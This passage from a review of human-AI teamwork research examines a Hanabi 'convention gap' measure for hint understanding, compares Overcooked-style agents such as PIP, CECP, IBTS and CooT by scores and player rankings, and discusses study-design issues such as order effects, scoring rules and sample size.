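N is the number of plays, p̂ is each play's probability of failing based on literal information, and y is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. If we expect 40% of plays to fail based on literal information and only 10% do, the gap is +30 percentage points.

The paper works through one card. Hints have told you that it is red or blue and that it is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. In your partner's hand and the discard pile, you can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. Subtracting every visible card from the deck leaves eight cards that yours could be:

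| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the eight fit (the red 2 and both blue 4s), so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%.

Now suppose you and your partner both understand that a hint means "play this card". The card must then be a red 2 or a blue 4, so playing it can't fail. The literal probability is still 5/8, because it is calculated without that understanding. Over many such plays, you would fail much less often than predicted, which gives a positive gap.

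Hints about the other cards in your hand can also narrow down what a card is. For example, if another card must be the last unseen red 2, this one can't be. Fukushima and colleagues therefore count the possible combinations for the whole hand. Treating each card separately would have raised the gap for human pairs by 2 percentage points.

### When the gap should be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

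- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. For example, the partner picks one of your cards at random and flips a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its number.
- You act only on what has happened in the game, without outside information such as a chat message or a glimpse of the deck.

With such a partner, every order of the deck that fits the game so far is equally likely. After the hint, the only reason to expect a blue 4 rather than a red 5 is the number of copies left. The literal probability is therefore correct, and cards like the one in the example fail five times in eight. Playing cautiously or recklessly doesn't change that rate, because your choice can use only information the calculation already includes.

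If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed something extra, but it doesn't prove that the player understood it. In one simulation, a bot played the newest card that its partner had just pointed to, without reasoning about what the hint meant. Its gap was +15.5 percentage points with a partner that tended to hint at playable cards. With simulated partners that met the second condition exactly, the gap was −0.01 points over two million plays, so the calculation seems sound.

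Fukushima and colleagues also stress that a larger gap does not by itself mean better cooperation. The gap can't exceed the average predicted risk, so a careful player is unlikely to have a large one.

### People took risks that paid off

The researchers applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. The human pairs played 425 games on the website Hanab.live in February 2026. The games between people and AIs involved 228 participants and come from *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017). For the AI pairs, Fukushima and colleagues simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based agents.

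| Who played the card | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AIs with AI partners | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The human pairs failed slightly less often than the AI pairs, even though the cards people played were about four times as risky as the AIs' cards, judging by literal information alone.

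The gap for AI pairs is weak evidence about whether their hints carried extra meaning. About 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, and such plays add zero to the gap whatever the partner's hints conveyed. Four of the seven agents never took a risk. Even if every play had succeeded, the AI pairs' gap could have been only +8.0.

Other AIs have much larger gaps. When the Off-Belief Learning agents played with copies of themselves, their gaps rose steadily from +1.6 at level 1, where agents take hints almost literally, to +21.7 at level 5.

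A follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), traced most of the remaining difference between people and level 5 to one rare situation, in which a player responds to a hint by playing a different card from the one it pointed to. In this situation, the gap after colour hints was +61.3 for people and +13.7 for level 5. The human pairs nevertheless scored lower, averaging 18.5 points a game compared with 24.2 for the level-5 agents.

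The human pairs are not typical players, either. They come from the website where Dizdarević and colleagues collected their games, and its community publishes and teaches its conventions. Two friends who are new to the game would probably have a smaller gap. The researchers also dropped games that ended early, which could have biased the result, but those games had a similar gap (+28.5).

#### Did people understand the hints?

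The best evidence that players understood their partners' hints comes from comparing the cards they played with the cards that looked safest. For each turn when someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues also checked whether the card in that hand with the lowest literal risk would have failed. In human pairs, those lowest-risk cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people actually played looked riskier on average but failed 5.3% of the time.

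People seem to have combined the latest hint with other information, rather than just following the simple bot's rule of always playing the most recently hinted card. On the same turns, that rule would have failed 26.7% of the time. This comparison changes only one move and keeps the rest of the game as it was, so it doesn't show how a player who always used the rule would do.

People with human partners rarely played cards that no hint had pointed to. When they did, 22% of these plays failed, compared with the 69% predicted from the literal odds. With AI partners, 84% failed, compared with a predicted 72%. People may have done worse than predicted with AIs because the AIs tended to hint at playable cards first, which made the remaining cards worse than average, or because people saw a meaning in the AIs' hints that was not there.

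### Similar risks with three different partners

Participants in Eger and colleagues' study played with three AIs. Outer looks for a playable card in the human's hand but names its colour or number at random. Intentional first decides what the human should do, then picks the hint most likely to achieve it and rejects hints that could prompt a mistake. Full chooses hints in the same way and also treats the human's hints as signals to play or discard.

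| AI partner | Predicted human failures | Actual human failures | Gap (percentage points) | Failures when people played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

People played similarly risky cards with all three partners but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. This is evidence that they didn't do worse with Outer simply because they gambled more.

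Outer's hints contained slightly more literal information. On average, each one ruled out 39% of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand, compared with about 36% for the other two partners. But only 44% of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. People played a card straight after 60% of Outer's hints, about as often as with the other partners. They seem to have treated all hints as suggestions to play, which was a mistake with Outer.

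Differences between participants probably don't explain this result, because the server picked an AI at random for every game. Of the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full. Practice could still have affected individual comparisons, since nobody balanced the order of the partners.

The AIs' own plays show why a large gap can be a bad sign. Full took risks based on human hints, and it had a gap of +16.9 percentage points but failed on 15.4% of its plays. Intentional and Outer played almost only cards that were certain to be playable, so they had gaps of zero and failed on less than 0.1% of their plays. The AI caused 917 of the team's 1,603 failures in games with Full, compared with 3 of 906 in games with Intentional.

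### Does a third failure cost all the points?

Fukushima and colleagues scored the games with two methods. Under strict scoring, a team gets zero after a third failure, while under partial scoring it keeps its points. The choice of method changes how human-AI teams compare with AI pairs.

| Team | Games ended by a third failure | Average score in the other games | Strict average | Partial average |
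|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 20.5% | 23.3 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Human-AI teams | 57.4% | 16.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| AI pairs | 26.0% | 14.5 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

With strict scoring, human-AI teams scored 3.5 points lower than AI pairs (95% interval 1.7 to 5.5). With partial scoring, there was no clear difference, as human-AI teams scored 0.4 points higher (interval from 1.0 lower to 1.7 higher).

The strict average is the share of games without a third failure multiplied by the average score in those games. For human-AI teams that is 0.426 × 16.9 ≈ 7.2, and for AI pairs it is 0.740 × 14.5 ≈ 10.7. The human-AI average is lower because those teams avoided a third failure much less often, although they scored more when they did.

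Strict scoring may be unfair to these participants because Eger and colleagues reported partial scores, and people who expect to keep their points have less reason to protect their last life. The log fits this explanation. With AI partners, people played cards with an average literal risk of 34% when they had three lives and 46% when they had one. But reckless players are more likely to be down to one life, so the difference doesn't prove that the scoring rule affected how people played.

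The tie under partial scoring depends on one very weak agent, Flawed, which will play a card that has only a 25% chance of fitting. Flawed took part in every AI-AI game that ended with a third failure. The published figures imply that AI pairs without Flawed averaged about 14.5 points under either rule. Human-AI teams scored about 7 points less than those pairs under strict scoring and more than 2 points less under partial scoring.

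Strict scoring also strongly favours a cautious partner. People averaged 12.1 points with Intentional, 7.2 with Full and 2.9 with Outer. In games that avoided a third failure, teams with Full scored more than teams with Intentional (18.5 against 16.4), but 61% of Full's games ended with a third failure, against 26% of Intentional's.

### Two people made half of the plays

Reusing old logs takes little effort, but Fukushima and colleagues had no control over who played or how much. Two participants made 8,201 of the 15,472 human plays with AI partners, or 53%. The median participant played two games, while the most active played 568. An average that weights every play equally therefore mostly reflects a few very active participants.

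One way to express this imbalance is the effective number of participants:

(w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where each w is one person's number of plays. If all 228 people had played equally, the result would be 228. Here it is 6.9, so by this measure the plays are spread about as evenly as if seven people had each made the same number.

The researchers checked how much this matters by calculating each person's gap separately and averaging the results, so that everyone counted equally. The overall gap fell only from +16.4 to +14.6. When they removed the two most active people, it was +16.8. The large difference between Outer and the other two partners also remained in both checks.

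When each person counted equally, Full's lead of 3.9 percentage points over Intentional became a deficit of 0.3, so the researchers don't claim that people understood one of these partners better than the other. Equal weighting also has a drawback, because 106 people played only one game, and a single game gives a very rough estimate of anyone's gap.

People who kept playing may also have been the ones who enjoyed it or did well. This is a problem, but researchers could use the log to treat it as evidence about preference. The server picked a new AI at random even when someone clicked "play again", so they could compare how often people continued after a game with each partner. If people continued more often after playing with Full than with Outer, that would be a rough revealed preference for Full. Players were choosing another game rather than the same partner, but the random assignment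 would make the comparison fair.

The three AIs also follow hand-written rules from 2017, and a modern partner might give very different hints. Fukushima and colleagues paired their own version of Full with several newer language models, including GPT-5.4, in shortened games without people. On 96% of the turns when it played a card, GPT-5.4 chose one that was certain to fit, so its gap was close to zero for the same reason as the simple agents' gaps. The result doesn't show whether it could understand a hint that went beyond the literal facts.

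The study has no data on what players thought of their partners, so nobody knows whether players think more highly of partners with a larger gap. The two may not match closely, because the gap covers only cards that someone plays. The Hanabi player who complained that a bot "just throws it away" was describing its response to a hint, but the calculation leaves out discarded cards.

Attig and colleagues collected ratings that could test the connection. In their Hanabi study, 94 people each played two rounds with another person and two with each of two AIs. If the moves were recorded, researchers could calculate the gap for each kind of partner and compare it with the ratings. A player makes only about ten plays in a game, so two rounds would give a rough figure for any one person, but 94 people should be enough to show whether there is a strong relationship.

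## Final rankings and per-round ratings in tests of new training methods

Papers that introduce a new training method usually report scores and players' opinions but little from the behaviour logs, whereas the Hanabi study of hints had detailed logs and no opinions. Researchers first test the new agent with AI partners, then report that people also scored higher with it and liked it better. Four recent papers follow this pattern but collect the opinions in different ways.

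### Keeping track of a partner you can't see

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, an October 2026 paper from the South Korean university KAIST, introduces an agent called PIP and tests it in a game set in a burrito kitchen. Two cooks grill meat or mushrooms, boil rice and deliver burritos before the orders expire. Each cook sees only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around them, so the partner is often out of view. PIP continually estimates where its partner is and predicts what the partner will do next.

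The researchers compared PIP with two earlier methods. GAMMA trains an agent with simulated partners from a model that can generate many styles of play. GOAT uses the same kind of model but searches for partners that do well with copies of themselves and badly with the agent.

The 66 participants followed a tutorial, practised freely for a minute and then played one two-minute game with each agent. The order was random, and they did not know which agent was which. After each game they rated statements about their partner on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers grouped these statements into six categories. At the end the participants ranked all three agents.

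| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (standard error) | 476.0 (22.7) | 370.4 (18.4) | 355.7 (19.7) |
| People who ranked it first | 48 | 8 | 10 |
| Coordination | 5.01 | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| Predictability | 4.83 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Adaptability | 4.89 | 3.11 | 3.29 |
| Role complementarity | 4.35 | 2.80 | 3.09 |
| Subjective experience | 5.02 | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| Overall | 5.27 | 3.18 | 3.45 |

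PIP came first on every measure. Its 105.6-point lead over GOAT is about 3.6 standard errors, even if we ignore that the same people played with both.

The screen showed the score during play, so players may have ranked the agents largely by points. The scores of the 18 people who put another agent first could help settle this. If most of them scored more with PIP, they must have been judging by something other than points, but the paper doesn't report their scores separately.

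### How certain is 48 out of 66?

PIP's first-place share is 48/66, or 72.7%. If p is the share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which here runs from about 61% to 82%. If people had ranked the three agents at random, each agent would have received about a third of the first places, or 22. Even the lower end of the interval is nearly twice that, so the preference for PIP is not a fluke of who took part.

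The two older agents are harder to rank because GOAT had the higher average score, but players ranked GAMMA first more often and rated it higher in all six categories. This could look like another case of people preferring the lower-scoring partner.

GOAT's 14.7-point lead in score is too small to distinguish from chance. Its standard error is about 27 points if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because the same people played with both agents. But the lead would be significant only if people's scores with the two agents had a correlation above about 0.92, which is very unlikely for single two-minute games.

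First-place choices also don't clearly favour either agent. Of the 18 people who ranked one of these two first, 10 chose GAMMA and 8 chose GOAT. If both agents were equally likely to be chosen, a split at least this uneven would occur about 81% of the time.

The ratings all point the same way but, like the six rankings in Liu and colleagues' study, they may reflect one overall impression. The researchers tested PIP against each rival but did not test the rivals against each other. Judging by their published p-values, the gap between two agents on these scales has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. GAMMA and GOAT differ by 0.42 points on one scale and by less than 0.3 on the other five.

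### What a first-place share leaves out

An agent's first-place share counts only the players who rank it first, so an agent that most players rank in the middle can have the same share as one that most rank last.

If nobody gave ties, we can work out the rest of the rankings. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, and only one set of counts for those orders fits the first places, the published test of the average ranks and the published effect sizes for PIP against each rival. The same counts also reproduce the published p-values.

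| Order, from best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| PIP, GAMMA, GOAT | 27 |
| PIP, GOAT, GAMMA | 21 |
| GAMMA, PIP, GOAT | 8 |
| GOAT, GAMMA, PIP | 6 |
| GAMMA, GOAT, PIP | 2 |
| GOAT, PIP, GAMMA | 2 |

GAMMA and GOAT have similar first-place shares (15% and 12%), but more people ranked GOAT last (35, versus 23 for GAMMA). Of all 66 people, 37 ranked GAMMA above GOAT and 29 ranked GOAT above GAMMA. This comparison includes everyone, not just the 18 people who ranked one of the two first, but the difference could still easily be due to chance (p ≈ .39).

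The full rankings also give PIP's net preference, which is 52% over GAMMA (50 people against 16) and 70% over GOAT (56 against 10). These figures are more useful than the first-place share because they depend much less on which other agents were tested. If the researchers had added a near-copy of PIP, the two would have split the first places, and PIP's share could have dropped to about 36% even if players liked it just as much. Its lead over GAMMA would have stayed about the same.

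According to the main text, people ranked the agents by how easy they were to cooperate with, but the appendix describes a ranking of the overall experience of working together. These rankings could differ, because someone might well find one partner easier to work with and another more enjoyable.

### One trained agent or eight?

The interval of 61% to 82% covers how other people might rank the same three agents, but not how the rankings might change if the researchers retrained PIP from a different random starting point. Two runs of one method can produce agents with different habits, as the lever game and the Hanabi codes showed. The researchers describe a single agent for each method, so every participant judged the same version of PIP.

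The researchers behind *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* dealt with this problem in November 2026. They trained eight agents with each method and drew one of the eight at random whenever a participant was due to play with that method. The uncertainty in a method's average score is then roughly

variance = (variance between people)/n + (variance between runs)/R

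where n is the number of people and R is the number of runs. With one run, the second part stays the same however many people take part.

Scores can vary widely between training runs of the same method. *Beyond Partner Diversity* reports 12 runs of a standard method in one two-player kitchen. They averaged 191 points, with a standard deviation of 66, and the best reached 284. If the spread were the same with human partners, a study that used one run would have an error of about 66 points from that choice alone. Using eight runs would reduce the error to 66/√8, or about 23. Drawing runs at random also stops researchers from comparing their own best run with an average run of a rival method.

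Eight runs is still a small sample. The 73 participants were split between two Overcooked kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so only four or five people in each kitchen played with the agent from any one run. A proper analysis would treat both the runs and the people as random samples, but the researchers compared scores with an ordinary test for two separate groups, which treats neither that way. The eight final agents also seem to have practised with the same six trained partners, so they may resemble each other more than agents from eight complete repetitions would.

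The study's new method, CECP, prepares an agent to play with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens. The researchers first train several self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens, then train the final agent with saved versions of them. Participants played with agents from the six methods in random order and rated seven statements from 1 to 5 after every game.

CECP had a significantly higher average score than all five rivals, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the rivals had trained specifically for those kitchens. Players also found CECP more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way.

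The researchers published the average scores and ratings as bar charts without the numbers, so it is hard to judge how big the advantages were. In the text, they single out only three of the seven statements, and these don't include "Overall, I enjoyed playing with the agent", the closest to a preference. Players didn't rank the agents, so a player who gave two of them the same rating never had to say which one they preferred.

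### Human teammates as a reference point

Ratings are hard to interpret on their own. An average trust rating of 3.5 out of 5 might be excellent or poor, depending on how people would rate a human teammate in the same game. *Beyond Partner Diversity*, from May 2026, includes that comparison.

Its new agent, IBTS, learned in two steps. The researchers first rewarded agents for actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. They then trained the final agent to steer the team towards ways of playing that had earned high scores. They compared IBTS with GAMMA and a maximum-entropy agent.

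Ten people each played with one AI teammate, and another 20 formed ten pairs that played with one AI teammate in kitchens for three cooks. Players could not talk. The game moved forward only when everyone had chosen an action, so the AI gained no advantage from acting quickly.

The researchers report significant leads for IBTS in two of the six combinations of team size and kitchen:

| Kitchen and team | IBTS | Maximum-entropy | GAMMA |
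|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one machine | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one machine | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

A soup is worth 34 points here, because the team also earns points for putting onions in the pot and for taking the soup out. IBTS's lead over the maximum-entropy agent in Pipeline is therefore one soup per game. The p-value for its lead over GAMMA there is .0039, the lowest possible with ten people under this test and correction, so all ten scored more with IBTS. In the other four combinations, ten people or ten pairs may have been too few to reveal a difference.

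After playing all three kitchens with a machine, people in the three-player teams rated that machine and their human teammate on matching questions about fluency, trust and reliability. They trusted the human more than any of the machines. People generally rated IBTS somewhat better than the other two machines, but the human ratings showed that even the best machine still fell short of a human teammate, which comparing the machines only with each other would have missed.

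The comparison somewhat favours the human teammate. Nearly all the participants took part in person, so they knew which teammate was human, and some may have been reluctant to give that person a low rating. The bargaining study found that labelling a partner as human or machine can by itself change how people treat that partner. People also played with the same human for all nine games but with each machine for only three, so they had more time to get used to the human.

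Both people played in every game, and a third person never took the machine's place. To find out how much a machine falls short of a person, researchers would also need to test teams with that substitution, preferably without telling the other players.

### Building a ranking one partner at a time

*CooT* used a drag-and-drop ranking, a compromise between comparisons after every two rounds and a single ranking at the end. After finishing with each partner, the player dragged that partner's picture into a list, ranking it against all the earlier partners. At the end the player confirmed the whole list.

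This way, people rank each partner while they remember it well. They still have to compare it with partners from earlier in a half-hour session, and they may be reluctant to rearrange a list they have made. If the software saved every version of the list, researchers could check how often people changed their minds.

The CooT agent uses its last five games with a partner to decide how to play the next one. Each of 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring, so that CooT had time to adapt. This is a sensible way to test an agent meant for repeated use, but it favours CooT, the only one of the four that learns from earlier rounds.

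| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum-entropy | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT ranked first for 18 of 36 people, with a confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. That is better than the 25% expected by chance with four agents. Its lead over the maximum-entropy agent is less certain. Of the 26 people who ranked one of those two first, 18 chose CooT and 8 chose the maximum-entropy agent, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

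The imitation agent, which copies the moves of other trained agents, scored almost as high as the maximum-entropy agent but had a far lower collaboration rating (2.0 against 3.4). Here the ratings do seem to measure something that the scores don't, though this difference was not tested. The maximum-entropy agent also beat the hidden-utility agent on every measure. People in the tomato study also preferred the maximum-entropy agent to the hidden-utility agent in this kitchen, so that result now looks less like chance.

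Players also wrote 144 comments. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to pick out those that mentioned adaptation, and a researcher checked its choices. Nine people mentioned CooT adapting, compared with three to five for each rival. Although the games were blind, the instructions to Gemini named the agents, so the sorting was not blind.

Gemini had instructions to skip any comment that mentioned improvement when it looked for negative comments. This rule favours an agent designed to improve from round to round, but CooT still received 13 negative comments, compared with 11 for the maximum-entropy agent.

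### When researchers test their own agents

In all four papers, the inventors of the winning agent also set up the agents it was compared with. They know their own method best and have usually spent the most time on it, so the other agents may do badly because nobody tuned them as carefully.

PIP's two rivals were designed for games in which the agent can see the whole kitchen, so the PIP researchers retrained them with the 7 × 7 view. PIP also had extra information in training, namely its partner's true position and actions. To see whether this explained PIP's lead, the researchers gave GAMMA a similar prediction task. In tests with AI partners, GAMMA's score fell from 163 to 89, while PIP scored 249. The extra information alone does not produce PIP's result, but GAMMA's designers might have found a better way to use it.

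A method's ranking also depends on which rivals it is compared with. The IBTS paper acknowledges that TALENTS does better than both of the rivals it used, but leaves TALENTS out because its ready-made high-level actions would have given it extra knowledge of the task. That is a fair reason, but it means that IBTS was not compared with the strongest rival the researchers knew of.

Their version of GAMMA also scored lower with people than the maximum-entropy agent in both combinations in the table, although GAMMA builds on maximum-entropy training. One study is not enough to tell whether the newer method is worse with people or this version of it was weak.

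We can't rank PIP, CECP, IBTS and CooT against each other, because none of the four human studies included another paper's winner. Two studies included GAMMA and three included a maximum-entropy agent, but the researchers set up their own version for each study.

The studies did take some precautions:

| Safeguard | PIP | CECP | IBTS | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, but kitchens in a fixed order | Yes |
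| Identities hidden from players | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Published questions | Pictures of the survey screens | All seven statements | Full questionnaires | Ranking screen and instructions |
| Several training runs per method | Not described | Eight | Not described | Not described |
| Preregistration | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Publishing study materials is useful even when it reveals mistakes. CooT's printed instructions list three kitchens and seven agents, but participants played in one kitchen with four agents, as the consent form correctly states. The error probably did not favour any agent, and readers can judge this for themselves because CooT includes both documents.

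Random order and hidden identities protect against bias from the players' expectations, but not from the researchers' choices, such as which kitchen to use, when to stop recruiting and which of several questions to emphasise. Preregistration, or publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data, would limit those choices. It would have been especially useful for CECP, which had seven statements and five rivals, and for IBTS, which had 12 comparisons of scores.

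Preregistration doesn't prevent researchers from testing a new method against weak versions of its rivals. To avoid this, they could ask the inventors of each rival method to supply their own trained agents, or have an outside group train all the agents and run the test.

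## How study design affects scores and preferences

Studies of AI teammates differ in their games, agents, players and questions, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. The table compares the main cases. The last row represents the recent papers on new training methods, most of which have similar designs.

| Study and game | People | Partners per person | Practice before scoring | When players gave opinions | Form of the question | Log measures | Did score and preference agree? |
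|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, Overcooked | 114 | 5 | One solo round | After every two rounds | Comparison | Movement, pot use | Yes, except for one tie in score with a clear preference |
| Yu and colleagues, Overcooked | 60 | 4 | Unlimited, with the partners | Before the scored games | Ranking | Onions passed, pot use, tomatoes added | Yes in two kitchens; scores about equal in three |
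| Liu and colleagues, Overcooked | 60 | 3 | At least one round with each partner | Before and after the scored games | Ranking on six questions | Valuable actions, fires | Yes |
| Siu and colleagues (2021), Hanabi | 29 | 2 | One game | After each game and at the end | Ratings, then a comparison | None | No clear difference in score, strong preference |
| Siu and colleagues (2025), Hanabi | 241 | 2 of 8 | One game with each partner | After each partner and at the end | Ratings, then a choice | Kinds of move in AI-only games | Weakly |
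| McKee and colleagues, Coins | 101, 99 and 301 | 4, 4 and 1 | Solo practice (third experiment) | After every two rounds; in the third, after one | Comparison; in the third, stay or leave | None used to predict preference | Partly; warmth predicted more |
| Biswas and colleagues, Overcooked | 36 | 4 | One round | After each round | Six ratings | Use of each other's actions | Not reported |
| Fukushima and colleagues, Hanabi with AI partners | 228 | 1 to 3 | None set | No data | No data | Convention gap | No data |
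| *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, burrito game | 66 | 3 | Tutorial and one minute | After each game and at the end | Ratings, then a ranking | None | Yes |

Players mostly prefer the partner with the higher score when scores differ a lot, but they often have a clear favourite even when scores are close. None of these studies reports a group that clearly preferred a partner with whom it scored clearly lower, although a few individual Hanabi players did.

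Preference seemed to follow the score in Overcooked but not in Hanabi, though the games themselves may not explain the difference. The 29 Hanabi players also earned almost nothing for a good score, played much longer games and made their final comparison at the end of a long session. Any of these could have weakened the link between score and preference.

### Order and practice

To find out how much the order of partners matters, researchers have to shuffle the order and then compare the results from different orders. Siu and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that people scored higher in the second block of games. Most other researchers only shuffled the order.

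Shuffling can still leave a bias if one partner teaches people more than another. In this invented example, half the players start with agent A and half with agent B:

| | Score with first partner | Score with second partner |
|---|---|---|
| People who start with A | 100 (A) | 140 (B) |
| People who start with B | 100 (B) | 110 (A) |

Agent A averages 105 points and agent B averages 120, even though both scored 100 with new players. The averages differ because playing with A first prepared people well for B, while the reverse order helped little. Researchers can check for this order effect by comparing only the scores with each person's first partner, but they lose half the data and can't compare each person's two scores.

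A study can also balance the order of partners only partly. In the Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues, people played with a human and two AIs. They played with both AIs in the same session, so the human partner came either first or last. If equal numbers of people had each of the four possible orders, every partner's average position was second, and steady improvement would affect each partner's average score equally. If people improved mostly at the beginning, the human partner was at a slight disadvantage, because half of the players met that partner first but only a quarter met each AI first.

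Participants also differ in their skill at working with AI, which Kulveit, Leech and colleagues consider a particularly important confounding variable (*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, 2026). A solo practice round teaches the controls and rules, but not this skill.

### Time with each partner

The time people spent with each partner varied widely between studies. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, players had one round of 200 steps with each agent, which would take 40 seconds at the speed of Strouse and colleagues' game. Players in the CooT study had eight rounds in a row with each partner.

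Short sessions favour partners that are easy to work with immediately. A participant in Strouse and colleagues' study wrote that finding the best strategy took quite some time with some partners but was "almost instant" with others. Longer sessions give people time to adapt to partners that take longer to get used to, but also to discover annoying habits. The agent's speed matters too, which is one reason the Tsinghua researchers slowed theirs down.

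No study in the table randomly varied how long people played with their partners. The reused Hanabi games can't substitute for such a study, because those players chose how long to continue. A proper test would randomly assign people to play, say, one, three or ten rounds with each partner, then check whether the ranking of the partners changes.

### Seeing the score before answering

Players who know the score may judge a partner by it. Yu and colleagues reduced this influence by collecting rankings before the scored games, and McKee and colleagues did so by hiding the running total. But no study in the table compared players who could see the score with players who couldn't, so we don't know how much seeing the score affects preferences.

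Hiding the score counter from a random half of the players would be a simple test, though an incomplete one, because players can count soups themselves. Researchers can also estimate what people would prefer if the scores were equal:

log-odds of preferring A = a + b × (score with A − score with B)

The number b measures how strongly preference follows the score, and a measures the preference for A when the two scores are equal. If a is 0.8, about 69% of people would prefer A in that case.

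A positive a doesn't prove that people liked A for reasons unrelated to performance. The score of a single round depends partly on luck, so two rounds can end with the same score even though A played better, and the players may have noticed. Averaging several rounds per partner reduces the effect of luck.

### Knowing that the partner is an AI

In Siu and colleagues' Hanabi studies, players knew that both partners were bots but not which was which. Hiding the bots' identities is a reasonable precaution if every partner is an AI. Knowing that the partners are bots may lower all the ratings, but it shouldn't change their order much.

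Players who aren't told what their partner is may guess, and their guess can depend on how the partner plays. Fukushima and colleagues mention a Hanabi study by Liang and others with 246 completed surveys. In it, 41% of people thought an agent designed to give hints with implied meanings was human, compared with 24% for a simpler agent. If people rated a partner one point higher when they thought it was human, this alone would raise the first agent's rating by 0.17 points more than the second's, on average. Researchers can check for this effect by asking players at the end what they thought their partner was.

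After the games but before the questionnaire, Attig and colleagues told players whether they had been playing with a human or an AI. The information could therefore affect players' answers but not how they played. This matters much less for comparing the two AIs with each other than for comparing them with the human, because players knew that both were AIs.

No study in the table varied what players knew about their partners. The researchers could have measured the effect of this knowledge by telling a random half of the players about their partners only after the questionnaire. The bargaining study that labelled some human players as AI suggests that researchers can't assume this knowledge has no effect.

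### How many people are enough?

Suppose each person plays with agents A and B, and researchers subtract each person's score with B from their score with A. With n people, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An average difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so that bad luck hides it only 20% of the time. The smallest difference that a study can reliably find is therefore about

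2.8 / √n

standard deviations. The same formula gives a rough figure for net preference if everyone picks one of two partners.

| People | Smallest average difference (standard deviations) | Smallest net preference | Split between the two partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.81 | 81% | 90 to 10 |
| 15 | 0.72 | 72% | 86 to 14 |
| 29 | 0.52 | 52% | 76 to 24 |
| 66 | 0.34 | 34% | 67 to 33 |
| 114 | 0.26 | 26% | 63 to 37 |

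The figures are slightly too low for small groups. The exact value for 15 people is about 0.78 rather than 0.72. Researchers need four times as many people to halve the smallest difference they can detect.

To turn these figures into points, researchers need the standard deviation of the differences, which is not the same as that of the scores. If the scores with both agents have standard deviation σ, and people's two scores have correlation r, then

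s = σ × √(2(1 − r))

Scores in Liu and colleagues' Quick kitchen had a standard deviation of about 48 points. With 15 people, the study could reliably detect one AI teammate's lead over another only if it was at least about 49 points, assuming people's scores with the two teammates were uncorrelated, or 35 points if the correlation was 0.5. These leads equal roughly two or three soups in a 100-second game. Liu and colleagues found a lead of 46 points, but they would probably have missed a useful improvement of one soup.

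With 29 Hanabi players and the margin of error of two to three points estimated earlier, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three to four points per game or more.

### Why many rounds from one person are not many people

Researchers can collect more data by having each person play more rounds, but the benefit grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Someone who does unusually well with agent A in the first round will probably do so again in the sixth, for the same reasons.

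Two things make the measured difference between agents vary. One is luck in each round, with standard deviation σ. The other is that agent A really does suit some people better than others. If the true difference varies between people with standard deviation τ, and each person plays m rounds with each agent, the standard error of the average difference is

√[(τ² + 2σ²/m) / n]

More rounds reduce only the part due to luck. Suppose σ is 45 points and τ is 20:

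| People | Rounds with each agent | Correct standard error | Standard error if each pair of rounds counts as a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 15 | 6 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 100 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

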